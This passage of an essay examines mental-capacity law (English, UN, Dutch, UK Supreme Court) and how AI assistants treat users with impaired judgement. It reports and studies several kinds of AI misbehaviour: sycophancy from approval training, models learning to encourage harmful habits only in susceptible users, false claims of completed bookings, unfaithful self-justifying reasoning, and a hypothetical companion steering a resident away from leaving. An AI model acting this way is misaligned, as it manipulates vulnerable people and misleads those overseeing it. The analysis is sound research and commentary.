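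Another judge might have ordered the operation, and critics object to that discretion. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2014 that paternalism and fear of risk among professionals had kept the Act from working as Parliament intended. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed requiring decision-makers to give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings, but Parliament didn't adopt the proposal.

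### The best interpretation of will and preferences

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the approach behind the Act. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interprets the disability convention's guarantee of equal recognition before the law, it argued that poor decision-making abilities never justify taking away someone's legal power to decide. It objected that assessors apply capacity tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume to measure the inner workings of someone's mind.

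The committee wants states to support disabled people in making their own decisions instead of letting others decide for them. If it is still not practicable to determine what someone wants after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

The committee allows such an interpretation only after real efforts to find out what a person wants have failed. Ruth can say that she wants a sausage, so on the most natural reading she should have it. She can also say that she wants to stay at home, so her family should look for the support that would let her. A company could easily market Ruth's assistant as a tool for finding the interpretation, but under the standard, something like a value learner would be needed only if she fell into a coma. Its work would then be much the same as under substituted judgement.

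One objection to the committee's standard is that it doesn't explain what to do when a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that "will" should mean a person's deeper, lasting commitments and "preferences" her present inclinations, with her will usually taking priority. That would help Jessica, but in Ruth's case someone would still have to decide whether she has revised her vegetarianism or lost her grasp of it, which takes something very like an assessment of her abilities.

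The committee asks for safeguards against undue influence, which would matter if a neighbour talked Ruth into signing over her house. Those safeguards wouldn't help with her falls, because she forgets them without anyone influencing her.

Some of the people the committee wants to protect also disagree with it. Gergel and colleagues point out that the committee has called for the complete abolition of involuntary treatment, yet most of their respondents wanted to be able to request that treatment for themselves. The committee could answer that a self-selected survey doesn't represent everyone doctors have detained, and that one person's wish for a directive shouldn't expose others to force. But abolition would also override the considered wishes of people like Jessica.

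### A written request for death

A Dutch case tested how far a patient's earlier instruction can prevail over her present behaviour. Dutch law lets a doctor end the life of a patient who can no longer express her will if she asked for this in writing while she still could. The doctor must also be satisfied, among other things, that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

The patient, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, wrote after her diagnosis in 2012 that she wanted euthanasia and did not want to live in a nursing home for people with dementia. In a later version, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was 74 and living in such a home. She sometimes said that she wanted to die and at other times that it was too soon. Her doctor, believing that she no longer understood the question, put a sedative in her coffee without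 telling her. The woman moved to get up during the procedure, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

A review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care, and a disciplinary court gave her a warning. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges, but a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court then considered the case to clarify the law, and held in April 2020 that a doctor may act on an earlier written request even when advanced dementia prevents the patient from confirming it.

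The request must cover the situation where the patient can no longer express her will. Doctors may look beyond its literal wording to what she meant, and must consider whether anything she now says or does suggests that her condition isn't the one she had in mind.

The result is close to Dworkin's view of Margo, but an important difference is that Margo was happy, while the Dutch law requires unbearable suffering. Critics object that the woman resisted a lethal injection, whatever she had once signed. Supporters can reply that a movement under sedation isn't a decision. The phrase "when I think the time is right" doesn't help either side much, because by the time the doctor had to interpret it, the woman could no longer make that judgement.

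The law requires a request, so a prediction can't replace one. If the woman had signed nothing, her doctor would have had no authority to act, even if a model had predicted with 99 per cent certainty that she would have wanted euthanasia. A record of her conversations could have helped the doctor to interpret the words she signed.

### Consent without capacity

The latest dispute in the United Kingdom is about where people live. Suppose Ruth's family moves her to a care home where staff watch her closely and don't let her leave. If that amounts to a deprivation of liberty under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it needs authorisation through a legal procedure, and she can ask a court to review it.

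In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" under which a person was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. Lady Hale wrote in her judgment that comfortable conditions made no difference, because "a gilded cage is still a cage". Lawyers took the ruling to mean that someone without capacity could never validly consent to such confinement, however contented she was.

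Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change the official guidance so that a person without capacity could consent by expressing wishes and feelings that went beyond acquiescence. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the minister had the power to do so. After a hearing in October 2025, the court ruled on 2 June 2026 that he did, and its seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*.

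The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains that valid consent under article 5 differs from legal capacity and depends on how a person actually understands and experiences her situation. Someone who can't decide about her care may still be aware enough of her surroundings to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If so, her wishes and feelings can count as giving or withholding consent. The court also replaced the acid test with an assessment of the whole situation, including how normal the setting is and what the restrictions are for.

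39 Essex Chambers' *The AGNI Reference (Deprivation of Liberty) [2026] UKSC 16* (2026) explains that the ruling also affects England and Wales because the capacity laws there and in Northern Ireland both take their definition of deprivation of liberty from article 5. The ruling took effect immediately, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. 39 Essex Chambers also point out that nobody can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights, because it decided no individual's rights.

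Under the ruling, if Ruth lacks capacity to decide where to live, others still make that decision in her best interests, but her feelings can now affect whether the legal safeguards apply. If she goes on refusing the care home, she isn't consenting, and close confinement there will probably need authorisation. If she settles in and says she likes her room, the home may no longer need authorisation. Her earlier views about care homes don't affect this kind of consent, which concerns her life there now.

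Some see the change as respect for people whose opinions the law used to ignore. But three charities that took part in the case, the National Autistic Society, Mencap and Mind, called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). Wells (2026) writes in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court arguably allowed a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody may be detained except by the law of the land.

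Their worry is reasonable, because a resident may seem content only because she has been sedated or has given up objecting. The justices acknowledged that some people communicate only through sounds or gestures and that their true feelings can be hard to establish. They held that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt, but the staff who have to notice that doubt may work for the home that benefits from the resident's consent.

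AI systems could make this problem worse. Suppose a care home gives Ruth a companion program that changes the subject whenever she asks to go home. She complains less, staff record that she is settled, and she loses an outside check on her confinement, although nobody has found that the home suits her better. A program that scored itself on her mood at each moment would score higher by changing the subject. Anyone assessing her consent should consider what she says when the program is off.

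### Who can hold authority for Ruth

Ruth's assistant can inform all these decisions, but it would need legal authority to make them. People usually give such authority through a power of attorney, a document in which one person, the principal, appoints another as her agent.

For centuries, an agent's power ended when the principal lost capacity. An agent acts with the principal's consent and under her control, and a principal who can't follow what her agent is doing can't correct or dismiss him. The off-switch game addresses a similar concern. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit without knowing that their client had become insane. The English Court of Appeal held that their authority had already ended and made them pay the other side's costs.

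This rule protected people from agents they could no longer supervise, but it also cancelled the arrangement just when they needed it. Virginia passed a law in the 1950s allowing "durable" powers of attorney, which continue after the principal loses capacity, and the other American states followed. England introduced a version in 1985 and replaced it in 2007 with the lasting power of attorney, under the Mental Capacity Act. Because the principal can no longer supervise the attorney, other checks are needed. An English attorney must act in the principal's best interests and register the document with a public office before using it, and a court can remove an attorney who abuses the role.

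Ruth couldn't appoint her AI assistant as her attorney in England. The Act requires an attorney to be an individual aged 18 or over, although a trust corporation may manage property and money. The same rule applies to deputies, whom courts appoint when someone has made no power of attorney. The Act doesn't mention AI systems, but this rule excludes all of them.

American law reaches a similar result less directly. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many states have adopted, defines an agent as a "person", a term that includes companies but not software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them and holds that a program can't be an agent. American commercial law uses the term "electronic agent" only for software that carries out transactions for someone. Idaho and Utah have gone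 further by passing laws against recognising AI as a legal person. No statute anywhere appears to let an AI system hold a power of attorney in its own name.

A company is a harder case. Where a state allows companies to act as agents for money matters, the maker of Ruth's assistant might accept an appointment and have its software do the work. The company would then owe her an agent's duties, including loyalty, and could hardly meet them if it also took commission from the supermarket.

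Ruth's daughter, as her attorney, could use the assistant too. She might let it pay the bills and ask it what Ruth used to say about hospitals. But she couldn't properly approve whatever it recommended about the care home, because Ruth would have chosen her to make that judgement.

Ruth may never have appointed anyone, and the assistant may go on ordering her food. Under English law she would still owe a reasonable price for necessary goods, and her other purchases would usually bind her unless the seller knew that she couldn't understand them. If the company behind the assistant kept selling to her after its software had marked her recent orders as confused, it might struggle to claim that it didn't know.

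## AI products in use by people with impaired judgement

OpenAI already runs software that looks for signs of illness in what people write to its chatbot, ChatGPT. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

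OpenAI looked for these conversations by writing detailed guides to what they look like, checking its definitions with outside experts, and using a system to flag likely matches. Nobody examined the users, so the system relied only on what they wrote. It might flag a novelist working on a deluded character, and miss a man who believes he is being followed but asks only about train times.

OpenAI accepts some false alarms so as not to miss too many real cases, and with a rare condition even a few can swamp the count. Suppose that 3 users in 10,000 really are psychotic or manic, and that the system catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 7.4 users in 10,000, close to the published figure, and only a third of those would be ill. (These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's post gives no real ones.)

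The two percentages also suggest that most of the flagged users' messages show no sign of illness. If these users write as much as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign. If mania makes them write twice as much, it is one in fourteen. An assistant that judged each message separately would treat most of their requests as ordinary, and many of them probably are.

Even a perfect count of psychosis wouldn't measure how many people lack capacity. A man who thinks newsreaders can hear his thoughts may still be able to choose his lunch. Ruth can lack the capacity to decide about the care home without ever writing anything that looks psychotic or manic. A hospital patient with delirium who sees insects on the ceiling might match the description of psychosis, although he needs someone to look for an infection.

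The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that several lawsuits allege it contributed to suicide and psychosis. Clinicians have also begun to publish individual cases. In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs from when she was becoming ill show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, so her case can't show how much the chatbot contributed to her illness.

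OpenAI reports that in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its updated GPT-5 model gave replies that met the standard in the company's own guide 92 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. However, clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI also estimates that substandard replies in such conversations fell by 65 per cent in actual use. Without the starting rate, that could mean a fall from 60 per cent to 21 or from 6 to 2. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announces another new default for ChatGPT.

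### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

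In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

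OpenAI's tests before launch missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, and later said this was the wrong decision. Users' approval had probably also helped to cause the sycophancy.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. It also gives no figures for how many people were ill when they used the update. But a person in a manic episode may press thumbs-up for a reply that she will regret in a month.

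OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help someone like Jessica, who could look back on her manic episode after she recovered. It would help Ruth much less, because she may not remember the conversation she is rating.

### Learning which users to please

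Training on approval can also produce a system that behaves well with most people and badly with a few. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is about to spend her savings on a boat. The chatbot could give a cautious reply, suggesting she sleep on it, or an encouraging one, finding her a boat. The company bases 35 per cent of a reply's score on a reviewer's verdict and 65 per cent on the chance of a thumbs-up. The reviewer gives the cautious reply 1 and the encouraging reply 0. For most users, the chance of a thumbs-up is 60 per cent for the cautious reply and 90 per cent for the encouraging one. For a manic user, the figures are 10 and 95 per cent. The cautious reply therefore scores higher with most users, but the encouraging one scores higher with the manic user.

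| User | Score for the cautious reply | Score for the encouraging reply |
|---|---|---|
| Most users | 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.74 | 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.59 |
| Manic user | 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.42 | 0.65 × 0.95 = 0.62 |

If 2 per cent of users are manic and the chatbot can't identify them, it scores best by being cautious with everyone. If it can identify them, it scores best by encouraging them. Encouraging them raises its average score by only about 0.004, but training rewards even small gains. A company that tested the chatbot on typical users would find nothing wrong.

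Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in an experiment with simulated users, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model on approval from other language models, which played people asking a chatbot for help. In one setting, the users described personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most of the simulated users approved of sensible advice. A few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else appropriately. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

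Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change in that model. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot had to book tickets and the booking failed. There, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that it had made the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. An assistant trained this way might respond to a failed taxi booking by persuading Ruth that she didn't really want to visit her sister, and the record would then show that she had changed her mind.

 

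The experiment can't show that any product does this to real people. None took part, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and the researchers wrote the feedback rules that made some simulated users susceptible. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, which found similar but milder effects when real people gave the feedback. The GPT-4o update, about five months later, suggests that real thumbs-up data can push a product towards flattery, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

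The experiment also gives a reason to distrust a system's own explanations. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, but it may not reflect what produced the reply. So if Ruth's assistant explained that it had overruled her for her own good, her daughter would need another way to check whether that was the reason.

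### Rules for a user who seems unwell

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may object to a request that seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. For most decisions, this is close to deference.

The document treats mania differently. In one example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flights to Iceland tomorrow. The recommended reply suggests rest and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and it doesn't list any flights. This rule is at the document's highest level, so users can't switch it off.

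The refusal is mild, because the user can find a flight elsewhere in a minute. But the recommended reply leaves out any question about what the trip would cost or whether the user can afford it, which someone assessing capacity would want to know. Relying on visible signs also misses people who make requests calmly, such as Frank when his Parkinson's drug made him gamble, or Ruth when she politely asks for sausages.

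When two instructions from a user conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. If Ruth had told the assistant never to order her meat, and it treated that as an ordinary message, it would follow her later request for sausages. The assistant should check before taking a step with serious consequences if it suspects a mistake, so it might ask whether she meant soya. If she said no, it would have little reason to refuse. Jessica would have a similar problem if she told an assistant to ignore her plan. The rule on mania might stop it from encouraging her, but withholding encouragement isn't the same as carrying out her plan.

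ChatGPT can also lose an old instruction when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process. The software then cuts the conversation down, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. This could give Ruth's present wishes priority over her earlier ones without anyone having decided that they should have it.

The document also allows an assistant to advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer, but never to contact the peer on its own initiative. So Ruth's assistant shouldn't write to her daughter just because it suspects dementia. Ruth could authorise this in advance, since the document lets a user agree with the assistant on what it may do. But every such agreement must have a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new one. This is a sensible precaution against software that keeps running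 unsupervised, but it recreates the difficulty with the old power of attorney, because Ruth's authorisation could expire when she can no longer renew it. She might instead renew it by pressing a button she doesn't understand.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the document. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which encourage involving parents, guardians and other trusted adults when there is a serious risk. The August 2026 update covers teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, among other topics. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies the separate principles on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs. Age is a convenient basis for such rules because it is the same for every decision. A rule for adults who lack capacity would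 have to apply to Ruth's decisions about her house but perhaps not to her choice of supper, and to a delirious patient tonight but not next week.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also care about their long-term wellbeing. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy, but if a life is at risk, it should point the person to emergency services. Whether it is healthy for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether they would endorse this on reflection. That test works for Jessica, who can reflect once she recovers, but for Ruth, someone would have to decide whether it applies to her past or present self.

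### Prompting someone who doesn't respond

Researchers have also built assistants for people with dementia. In 2008 Alex Mihailidis and colleagues reported a trial of COACH, which guides people through washing their hands. A camera follows the person's movements, and if she gets stuck, the system prompts her or calls a carer. Six people with moderate to severe dementia took part and needed much less help from carers when the system was on.

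COACH's designers chose its goal, and the system tries to learn only how much help the person needs, not whether she wants clean hands. Someone who ignores a prompt to pick up the soap may not have understood it, or may not want to wash. A system that assumes the goal will tend to treat both as a need for more help. This is usually harmless for handwashing, but the same design would be alarming in an assistant that prompted Ruth to pack for the care home and treated her refusal as a failure to follow instructions.

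None of these products is an explicit value learner like Ruth's assistant, and each would handle a refusal differently.

| System | What it works towards | What it does when she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| COACH | A goal that its designers chose | Prompts her again or calls a carer |
| Chatbot trained on approval | Replies that score well, partly because users like them | Learns to avoid replies that people reject |
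| Chatbot following written rules | Her request, within those rules | Accepts the refusal unless a higher rule applies |
| Value learner | Its estimate of what she values | Revises the estimate, by an amount that depends on the choice noise it assumes |

A chatbot trained on approval may give in to whatever Ruth wants at the moment, while a value learner that treats her recent choices as very noisy may keep ordering lentils no matter what she says.

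A company could easily combine a chatbot that talks to Ruth with a value learner that uses her answers. If training on approval had taught the chatbot to avoid upsetting her, it might ask whether she was happy at home and never mention the falls. She would say yes, and the value learner would count her answer as new evidence that she wanted to stay.
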